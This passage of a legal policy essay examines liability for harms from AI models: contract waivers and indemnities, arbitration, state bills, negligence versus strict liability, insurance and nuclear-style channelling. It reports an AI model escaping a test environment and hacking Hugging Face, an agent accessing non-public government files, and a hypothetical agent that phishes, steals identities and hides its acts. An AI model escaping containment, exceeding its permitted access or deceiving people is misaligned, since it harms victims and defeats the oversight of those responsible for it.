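| California SB 1047 | Not for liability under the Act | Not in exchange for access | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act | No | Probably, if the developer is solvent | In committee when last reported |
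| Colorado SB 26-189 | Depends on other law | Not for the developer's own discrimination | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas oilfield statute (for comparison) | Depends on other law | Not for the other firm's negligence, unless insured | In force |

### Arbitration and choice of law

A firm that can't remove a claim by contract may still be able to require that it go to private arbitration instead of court. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes most arbitration agreements enforceable and overrides state laws that single them out. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple had sued over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act overrode a California rule that often voided contract terms barring class actions like theirs.

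SB 1047 probably couldn't have stopped a developer from requiring its customers to arbitrate. Such a requirement would have had little effect on claims under the bill, because the Attorney General, who would have brought them, had signed no contract with the developer.

Congress can forbid arbitration clauses, but it must do so clearly. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the law on credit repair voided any waiver of a consumer's rights and required firms to tell consumers that they had a "right to sue". The AI LEAD Act's ban on terms that rule out "any forum or procedure" is stronger, but it would be safer to mention arbitration by name.

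Firms can also choose the law that governs their contract. American courts generally respect that choice, but they may refuse if it would violate a fundamental policy of a state with a materially greater interest in the dispute. A Colorado employer and a developer based elsewhere might choose another state's law to preserve an indemnity, but a Colorado court would probably refuse to apply that law because Colorado has declared such terms contrary to public policy. A court in the developer's home state might be more willing to apply it, so developers have a reason to choose the court as well as the law.

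Firms can get round even a federal ban on waivers by choosing foreign law and courts in their contracts. American investors in Lloyd's, the London insurance market, sued it under U.S. securities laws, which void any waiver of their protections. In *Richards v. Lloyd's of London* (1998), a federal appeals court still enforced contract clauses that sent disputes to England under English law, partly because English law gave the investors adequate remedies. An AI statute could prevent this by voiding choice-of-law and forum clauses that remove its protections.

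These clauses matter to users, and to a deployer trying to recover what it has paid.

### Subsidiaries, sales and refused customers

Developers can also put a model in a company with little money. Under SB 1047, courts were to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their structure to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. A similar rule was in the bill as early as the March 2024 version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

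If a developer worth $1 billion moved its model into a subsidiary worth $10 million, the state could have pursued the parent for whatever the subsidiary could not pay. But it would have had to prove why the companies chose that structure, and companies also create subsidiaries for tax reasons or to attract investors. The rule also covered only affiliates, so a developer could have sold the model to an unrelated firm with few assets.

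New York's RAISE Act expressly allows a firm to pass its duties as a large developer to a buyer by selling all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $10 million, but a buyer worth $1 million can lose at most $1 million. A law could prevent this by requiring the model's owner to hold a minimum amount of insurance.

Firms can also avoid liability by refusing risky customers, as the suppliers of implant materials did. Colorado's law gives AI firms a reason to refuse in name only, because a general-purpose chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets or intends it for decisions about jobs, loans and the like, and if an acceptable use policy forbids such uses.

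If a developer enforced that policy, some employers would lose a useful tool. It could instead publish the policy and ignore thousands of employers who use the chatbot to rank applicants. Evidence about its marketing might show that the policy is a pretence. But under Colorado's law, a developer that knows about a use must supply documentation only if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. A better rule would treat a use as intended once the developer knows it is common and keeps charging for it.

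### Void terms that still deter claims

A void term can save a company money even though no court will enforce it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, argues that most people believe what their contracts say about their rights and few disputes reach a judge. If one does, the court usually ignores the void term, so the company is no worse off for having included it.

In an experiment, Meirav Furth-Matzkin gave people different versions of a lease and asked whether the landlord would be liable for property damage. Participants could search the web and earned money for a correct answer.

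| What the lease said | Share who thought the landlord was liable |
|---|---|
| The landlord is liable (enforceable) | 89% |
| Nothing about liability | 72% |
| The landlord is not liable (unenforceable) | 32% |

The void term reduced the share of people who knew their rights by 40 percentage points compared with the lease that said nothing on the issue. This is the fairest comparison because striking out a void term would leave the lease silent.

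An effect that large could decide whether a developer tests its model. Suppose a faulty agent costs its users $100 million in total, the odds and testing costs are the same as in the fire example, and only users who believe the developer is liable make a claim. If the terms of use include nothing about liability, users collect $72 million. Testing then saves the developer $2.88 million a year, so it tests. If the terms include a void disclaimer, users collect $32 million and testing saves only $1.28 million a year, so the developer doesn't test.

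The leases were hypothetical, and people who think they have a claim don't always pursue it. But studies of real contracts suggest a similar effect. Wilf-Townsend cites a survey of more than 11,000 American workers about noncompete clauses, which forbid them to join a competitor. About 40% of those with such a clause said it was one reason they had turned down a competitor's offer, and the figure was about the same in states that don't enforce the clauses.

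Companies don't always remove such terms after learning they are void. A study of about 170,000 Philadelphia leases found at least one unenforceable term in more than half of those not covered by housing-subsidy rules. Edward Cheng, Ehud Guttel and Yuval Procaccia found organisations that kept using a liability waiver after a court had struck it down.

Wilf-Townsend would penalise sophisticated firms that put clearly unenforceable terms in mass contracts. Such a firm can pay a lawyer once to check its form, whereas each customer would have to pay separately. In the example above, the void disclaimer saves the developer $1.12 million a year, cutting its yearly cost from $2.72 million to $1.6 million. If the authorities caught the developer one year in four, a penalty of about $4.5 million each time would cancel the gain.

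The AI LEAD Act could work this way, because it forbids developers from including the offending term and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties. SB 1047 and Colorado's law only make the term void. But when the standard is vague, a penalty may lead developers to drop reasonable liability caps too, because they can't tell which ones a court will find unreasonable. Wilf-Townsend therefore confines the penalty to clear cases.

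His evidence comes from tenants, workers and consumers. A deployer with its own lawyers is less likely to misunderstand its rights, but it may still honour a void indemnity if its product depends on the developer's model and it fears losing access. A law that bans indemnities between firms might therefore also need to ban retaliation.

### Between default and mandatory rules

Between free bargaining and a complete ban, a legislature can let parties replace a default rule only if they meet certain conditions. In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), Ian Ayres called these conditions "altering rules". They can be easy to meet, such as a signature, or deliberately demanding. Ayres suggested demanding conditions when a default deserves some protection but the case for a mandatory rule is too weak.

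The law could make opting out expensive, so that firms do it only when they have much to gain. In the running example, however, a $1.7 million fee would stop a good waiver and allow a bad one. The good waiver, by a deployer with an effective cut-off, saves the two firms $1.5 million a year. The bad one, by a deployer that mistakes a 5% risk for 1%, appears to save them $2 million, because the developer avoids $3 million in costs and the deployer expects to pay only $1 million for fires.

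Ayres also discussed conditions that teach people about a term and test whether they have understood it. A law could require the deployer to write down its own estimate of the yearly risk, and the developer to correct that estimate if its data showed otherwise. The mistaken deployer would write 1%, learn that the figure was 5%, and refuse the waiver, while the deployer with the cut-off would still agree to it. The rule would cost little, but it depends on developers having the data and reporting it honestly.

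The law could also let only large, insured deployers waive their claims. Suppose a deployer must hold $100 million of insurance before it can sign a waiver. An insurer that knows the true risk will charge at least $5 million a year to cover an untested model. A deployer that expected to pay $1 million will see its mistake and reject the developer's $1.5 million discount. If the insurer knows no more than the deployer, the deployer will still sign the bad waiver, but the neighbour will at least receive full compensation.

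Insurance is a better condition than size because an insurer has a reason to investigate the risk. But an insurance condition would shut out small deployers with good safeguards if they couldn't find or afford a $100 million policy.

A minimum cap would let the firms limit the developer's liability, but not below a certain amount. The right minimum is the cost of a precaution divided by how much it reduces the probability of harm. For the tests, this is the $50 million threshold found earlier. A developer that bears at least that much of the loss from each fire will run the tests, and the firms can divide the rest of the loss as they like.

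The minimum could be much lower for a developer with many customers. If one round of tests protects 1,000 deployers and prevents 40 fires a year, the developer will pay for the tests as long as each fire costs the developer at least $50,000. Even a cap of $1 million, equal to a year's fees, would be enough to make testing worthwhile.

A cap that low would still weaken the developer's other safety work. If the developer pays only $1 million of each $100 million fire, it will spend another dollar on safety only if that dollar prevents at least $100 of harm. It would run the basic tests, because they cost so little relative to the harm they prevent, but it would skip a further measure that cost $50 million a year and prevented one fire.

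## Whether catastrophic risk justifies developer liability that cannot be waived

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might help a terrorist make a virus or might attack a power grid on its own. Supporters of non-waivable developer liability argue that such a disaster would cost more than any deployer could pay, that the developer can do the most to prevent it, and that contracts would let the developer pass the cost to someone else. The first two claims are plausible, but the third is weaker because most victims would have no contract with anyone involved.

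### Victims who signed nothing

A ban on waivers wouldn't help people who caught an engineered virus, because they would keep their claims whatever the firms had agreed, just as the neighbour would in the running example.

A developer may have no customer with whom to reallocate risk. When an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI was using the model itself, so no deployer had waived a claim or promised an indemnity. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) treats the incident as an example of the risks of internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it.

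After an incident like this, the victim first needs a legal claim. Ramakrishnan explains that product liability law applies only when someone sells or distributes a product, so it doesn't cover a model that its developer never released, that an employee steals, or that a foreign spy intercepts on its way to a government laboratory. Negligence can cover all three because it rests on a general duty of care. In 2008, for example, Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use.

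Negligence law can also leave victims uncompensated. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government statistics portal. A victim of a similar break-in in the United States might have lost only the cost of investigating it, and courts often reject claims for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan adds that some unauthorised computer access may break American criminal law without being a tort. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for charges against OpenAI, but a criminal conviction doesn't necessarily compensate the victim.

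Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a jury infer carelessness when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The victim would not have to find an expert to explain which safety measure the developer had missed. This would help because many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access.

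A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, would go further by making developers liable in some cases even if nobody could identify a precaution they should have taken. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025), who helped design the bill, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it.

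A ban on waivers would still help some victims, because hundreds of millions of people have accepted a chatbot's terms. Suppose a model's attack on a power grid does $100 billion of damage, and people with accounts at the developer suffer 40% of it. The attack had nothing to do with their accounts, but if courts applied a $100 liability cap in the terms to those people, the developer would owe only about $60 billion. A law could prevent this by limiting such terms to harm that arises from the customer's own use of the product.

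### Statutes that remove bystanders' claims

A legislature can take away a bystander's claim without the bystander's consent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes a bill that would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could meet these requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

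Quartz (2026), citing Wired, reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. Critical harms under the bill include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing. The damage threshold also gives developers an incentive to choose the more harmful of two careless ways to release a model. Suppose each has a 1% chance of causing an accident, with property damage of $900 million in one case and $1.1 billion in the other. The developer would expect to pay $9 million for the smaller accident and nothing for the larger one.

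There is a reasonable case for some kind of liability shield. A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes, but receives only part of the benefit, may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. A shield can also give developers a reason to publish safety information. And in a disaster whose damages far exceed what the developer can pay, a shield deprives victims only of the part of their claims they could have collected.

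In his essay on Hyperdimensional, Ball lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches and internet services among the technologies that developed with limited liability. He suggests that AI developers might accept a regulator or follow agreed best practices in return for protection from lawsuits. One reader objects in a comment that making an injured bystander bear the loss is also a policy choice, and that the developer could have prevented the harm far more easily than the bystander.

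The vaccine example suggests that a fair exchange might include a review before release and a compensation fund. American law protects makers of COVID vaccines from most injury claims, but regulators reviewed the vaccines before anyone could use them, and a federal programme compensates some people with serious injuries. The official summary of SB 3444 mentions neither a review nor a fund.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would make developers liable if their models cause a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Fortune (2026) reported in April that experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Illinois instead enacted a law that, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026), requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker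 signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

Congress could also remove claims by overriding, or preempting, state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Its main restriction covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

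An ordinary negligence claim probably doesn't fit that description, because negligence law applies to everyone. A statute that made AI developers strictly liable, or stopped them from using indemnities, would be more likely to fit it. Whether a federal statute preempts injury claims depends heavily on its exact wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal boating statute that preempted certain state "laws and regulations" did not preempt injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute preempting state "requirements" barred many claims over medical devices that federal regulators had approved.

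Senators are negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a September Reuters report that the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The draft would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text. If the final bill overrode negligence claims and let only the government enforce the new duty, victims would be no better off than under SB 3444.

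The usual argument for preemption is that developers sell the same model nationwide and can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a version of this argument, fearing that varied state rules would hurt small developers most. Weil replies that the basic rules of negligence are much the same everywhere, and that strict liability has no compliance steps that could differ between states. This reply addresses the difficulty of complying better than the cost of liability, since juries and limits on damages vary from state to state.

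### When the developer can't pay either

Suppose the victims keep their claims and no contract can reduce them. A developer can still be judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but is more profitable. If the developer has $900 billion, its choice looks like this:

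| | Safer release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10bn | $50bn |
| Developer's expected payment under strict liability | $9bn | $9bn |
| Developer's expected payment under negligence, if a court considers only the safer release reasonable | $0 | $9bn |

Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the riskier release even if that earns only one dollar more. Under negligence, the safer release saves the developer an expected $9 billion, so it chooses the riskier one only if the extra profit exceeds $9 billion.

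Even if the safer release only cut the developer's chance of losing a negligence case from 90% to 60%, it would save the developer an expected $2.7 billion. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use this prospect to persuade its leaders to follow good safety practices, an argument they can't make under strict liability.

But negligence falls well short of solving the problem. The riskier release adds $40 billion of expected harm, so it shouldn't go ahead if it would earn the developer an extra $20 billion and benefit nobody else. The developer would choose it anyway, because being careful would save it at most $9 billion.

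A second example from Ramakrishnan shows how much depends on the court's standard. A developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The table adds the developer's expected costs, including the programme's cost.

| Programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence if the advanced programme is enough |
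|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m | $200m |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, and under negligence it chooses the advanced one if a court would accept that as reasonable care. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would choose the basic one, because running it and risking bankruptcy costs only $60 million. Courts can therefore get less safety from a firm that can't pay damages in full by requiring the ideal standard than by accepting a lower one.

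Ramakrishnan also warns that expecting bankruptcy can make a developer more reckless. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has caused a disaster and expects to owe $200 billion when the case ends in two years. Its shareholders will lose everything unless it makes more than $150 billion before then. They may therefore find it attractive to rush out a dangerous new model with a 10% chance of earning $200 billion, since they will lose nothing more if it fails.

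A ban on indemnities could leave even less money to compensate victims. Ramakrishnan notes that several frontier developers work closely with large cloud companies. If such a partner promised to pay up to $50 billion of what the $5 billion developer owes to victims, the victims could collect $55 billion instead of $5 billion. The partner would also have good reason to insist on the comprehensive programme, because with $55 billion at stake, the programme would be the cheapest choice for the two companies together, even under strict liability.

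SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have voided a partner's promise to indemnify the developer for liability under the bill if the partner had made it in exchange for access to the model. A ban designed for catastrophes should still allow indemnities from firms that can pay and that victims couldn't otherwise recover from.

### Strict liability when nobody knows how to make a model safe

Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts to take too narrow a view of carelessness. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but usually not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, Weil expects courts to check whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

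Under strict liability, the developer has to make that judgment itself, because it pays for the harm even if no known technique could have prevented it. Weil sees this as an advantage when experts disagree about the danger, because a regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a model is, while a strictly liable developer pays according to the harm that occurs.

Ramakrishnan disagrees about what courts would do. Courts have sometimes treated going ahead with a dangerous activity as negligent in itself. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company could be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

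Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions. This is only modest support, since the cases are at an early stage and a developer has good reason not to tell a jury that it released a model nobody could control.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about proof of causation. A victim suing for negligence must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. If a developer skipped some tests and its model later gave dangerous advice, the victim may struggle to show that the tests would have found the problem. Weil considers this difficulty a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the causation requirement once a victim has strong evidence of carelessness, as they did for workers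 with cancer caused by asbestos.

Strict liability can also discourage developers from releasing useful models. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion, give the rest of society another $10 billion in benefits, and cause $4 billion of expected harm through misuse. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $2 billion by releasing the model and so would not release it. A court applying negligence could decide the release was reasonable because society as a whole could expect to gain $8 billion.

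Weil thinks people overstate the danger that liability will discourage investment in AI. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm it causes, just as factories still make useful goods when they pay for their pollution. This argument works for a model whose buyers pay for most of its benefits. It is weaker for an open model that anyone can download free and use to defend a computer network, because the developer receives little of the benefit.

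A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new virus. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is plainly dangerous, but a model that finds weaknesses in computer code helps both attackers and defenders. American courts also hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and several developers may soon have models with the same capabilities.

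### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil also addresses the developer's limited assets in another way. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, his article due in 2027, proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, for accidents that suggest a much worse disaster could have happened. For example, an agent that deceives people into joining a drug trial might harm only a few of them, but the accident would show that the developer had released a model that would deceive people to reach its goal. The developer would pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it was still solvent.

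The amount can be worked out for Ramakrishnan's $900 billion developer. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, A the developer's assets, and q the yearly chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. The punitive award for each smaller accident should be:

p × (H − A) / q

If the smaller accident has a 25% chance of happening each year, the award is $4 billion for the safer release and $164 billion for the riskier one, so the developer expects to pay $1 billion or $41 billion a year in awards. Adding the $9 billion it already expects to pay for a catastrophe brings its expected cost to $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, the same as the expected harm. It would then choose the riskier release only if that earned it at least $40 billion more.

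The formula works only if smaller accidents are reasonably common. If they were as rare as the catastrophe, the award for the riskier release would be $4.1 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay. If no smaller accident came before the disaster, there would never be an award.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, a $164 billion award would be more than 3,000 times the compensation. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need a different legal form, such as a fine set by statute.

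### Risks that developers ignore or avoid investigating

Large awards for small accidents would also give developers a reason to hide them. Ramakrishnan worries that liability in general already has this effect. A developer can use test results to show that it was careful, but the same results may be evidence that its model caused the harm and that it knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Companies selling toxic substances have faced the same choice about whether to investigate. Regulators put less pressure on AI developers to do so, and society depends on them more, because they employ many of the people who understand the risks.

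The earlier result that strict liability removes a seller's reason to stay ignorant of risks depends on the assumption that victims will be fully compensated. A developer that can't pay, or that expects victims to have trouble proving what caused their losses, still has reason not to investigate those risks.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it. Suppose that if the developer runs the model only on its own computers, there is a 10% chance each year that misuse leads to a $1 billion cyberattack, and victims could use the developer's records to prove the model's link to the attack half the time. Publishing the weights raises the yearly risk to 20%, but victims could then prove the link in only one of 20 attacks. Under strict liability, publishing would cut the developer's expected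 payments from $50 million to $10 million a year even though it doubles the risk. Under negligence, the developer has to consider that a jury might find publication careless.

Legislatures could encourage developers to investigate harms. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone after failing to look for the harm, report it, or hire independent experts to check for it. After a catastrophe, the company's directors and senior managers could be personally liable if they had never hired such experts. Companies commonly promise to reimburse their directors for legal claims and buy them insurance. To make directors bear the loss themselves, a law would therefore need to limit those promises. That would be a better-targeted mandatory rule than voiding every indemnity in the supply chain.

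Disclosure is also a practical problem. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that officials were furious at waiting months to hear about the break-in at the statistics portal. Fear of lawsuits may not have contributed to the delay, but a duty to report within days would help victims whatever the cause.

Ball thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent extreme disasters, because the possible losses are so large that managers tend to ignore them. He also points out that nobody has good quantitative models of these risks. If he is right, neither an indemnity nor a ban on indemnities will change what developers do about them. Ramakrishnan suggests that fear of lawsuits may partly explain why developers take some severe risks seriously, and notes that Anthropic delayed the public release of a model with exceptional hacking abilities.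 But a company could delay such a model for many other reasons, so the delay doesn't settle the disagreement.

### The nuclear precedent

Ball mentions nuclear power as a model for insuring catastrophes that managers would otherwise ignore. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, which many countries have joined, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable to people harmed by an accident, and they can't sue the company that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must have insurance or other funds, and many countries cap what it owes.

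Channelling combines mandatory and default rules. No contract can move the victims' claims from the operator to a supplier. But the operator can recover its losses from a supplier if their contract expressly allows it, so the firms can still divide the final cost.

India's 2010 nuclear liability law took a different approach, letting operators recover from suppliers of defective equipment even if their contract didn't provide for it. Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there, and India dropped the rule in 2025. Some makers of medical plastics reacted to liability the same way in the 1990s, and suppliers may do so again if an AI law exposes them to losses they can't limit.

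The American system, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, lets victims sue suppliers but requires the operator's insurance to cover the suppliers' liability. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a sufficiently serious accident, the law can also protect victims by requiring operators and insurers to waive some of their defences, including the argument that nobody was at fault.

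An AI deployer resembles a nuclear operator and a developer resembles a reactor maker, so copying nuclear law directly would put all the victims' claims on the deployer, often the poorest firm in the supply chain, and protect the developer, which could have tested the model.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also proposes making a single company liable, but chooses the developer. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable to outsiders for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law would cap that liability and require insurance for it. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers, advise them on safety and even lobby for stricter regulation, as insurers of nuclear plants have done.

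Making developers exclusively liable would fit the structure of the AI industry. A few companies build frontier models and thousands use them, so an insurer can examine the developers much more closely than their customers. Victims would also know whom to sue. But a deployer that had switched off its safeguards would owe the victims nothing. The developer would need a contractual right to recover from careless deployers, and a complete ban on indemnities would take that right away.

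Capped liability also leaves the largest losses unpaid, but a company without a cap may still be unable to pay them. Japan doesn't cap nuclear operators' liability, and the owner of the Fukushima plant needed government money to survive after the 2011 disaster. The government has put the disaster's cost at more than ¥20 trillion.

### How much insurance would be enough

Commercial insurers couldn't cover a $5 trillion disaster either. The broker Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a combined capital of less than $1 trillion in 2025. The nuclear system spreads losses over more than 90 reactors, whereas a pool of five AI developers that each promised $20 billion would have only $100 billion.

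Even so, insurance can improve safety without covering the whole loss. In the three-programme example, a strictly liable developer chooses the comprehensive safety programme once its assets and insurance together exceed $37.5 billion. A developer with $5 billion in assets would therefore need a little over $32.5 billion of cover, even though the catastrophe would cost $200 billion. This again assumes that the insurer can recognise the safer programmes and charges less for them.

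Limited insurance works less well when the choice between releases affects the size of a disaster rather than its probability. Ramakrishnan's two releases each carry a 1% risk. An insurer with a $30 billion policy would lose $30 billion in either disaster, so it would charge $300 million for each release and have no reason to prefer the one with the smaller potential disaster.

In a second paper from 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government insure losses that private insurers can't cover, and charge developers mandatory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. The $900 billion developer would pay $1 billion for the safer release and $41 billion for the riskier one. This would give it the same incentive as Weil's punitive damages, without waiting for a smaller accident. Ball's inattentive managers would also find a yearly bill harder to ignore than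 a distant lawsuit. But if the experts put the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the developer would pay a tenth of the right amount.

### Regulation before release

Regulation can apply before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on the developer's wealth. In 1984, Shavell compared regulation with liability and found that regulation becomes more attractive when firms can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Both are true of many possible AI catastrophes. Liability has the advantage when firms know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them, as frontier AI developers do.

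Weil emphasises the second point. Regulators may ban the wrong thing, and a developer that only has to follow a list of rules has little reason to do more. Once a regulator has approved a model, the developer may also have less reason to keep improving its safety. Under liability, a developer gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it would otherwise pay for.

Ramakrishnan favoured liability over detailed regulation in a 2024 newspaper article, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. The 2026 article still defends negligence but calls prior regulation urgent. Independent experts or officials would have the power to ensure that developers investigated and reduced their risks. This power addresses developers' incentive not to test, which liability can make worse.

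California, New York and Illinois have taken the first steps, with laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois audits are mainly meant to prevent harm, but they could also give courts and insurers better evidence of a developer's care. The Senate draft would go further by letting the government stop a release.

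In the accident at Hugging Face, the model escaped before OpenAI offered it to customers, so stopping a release would not prevent an accident like that. Rules for frontier models therefore also need to cover testing and internal use. A regulator could require a developer to show that its test environment is secure before letting a new model run code. The developer could not change that duty by contract with its customers, and the duty would apply even if the developer were too poor to pay for a disaster.
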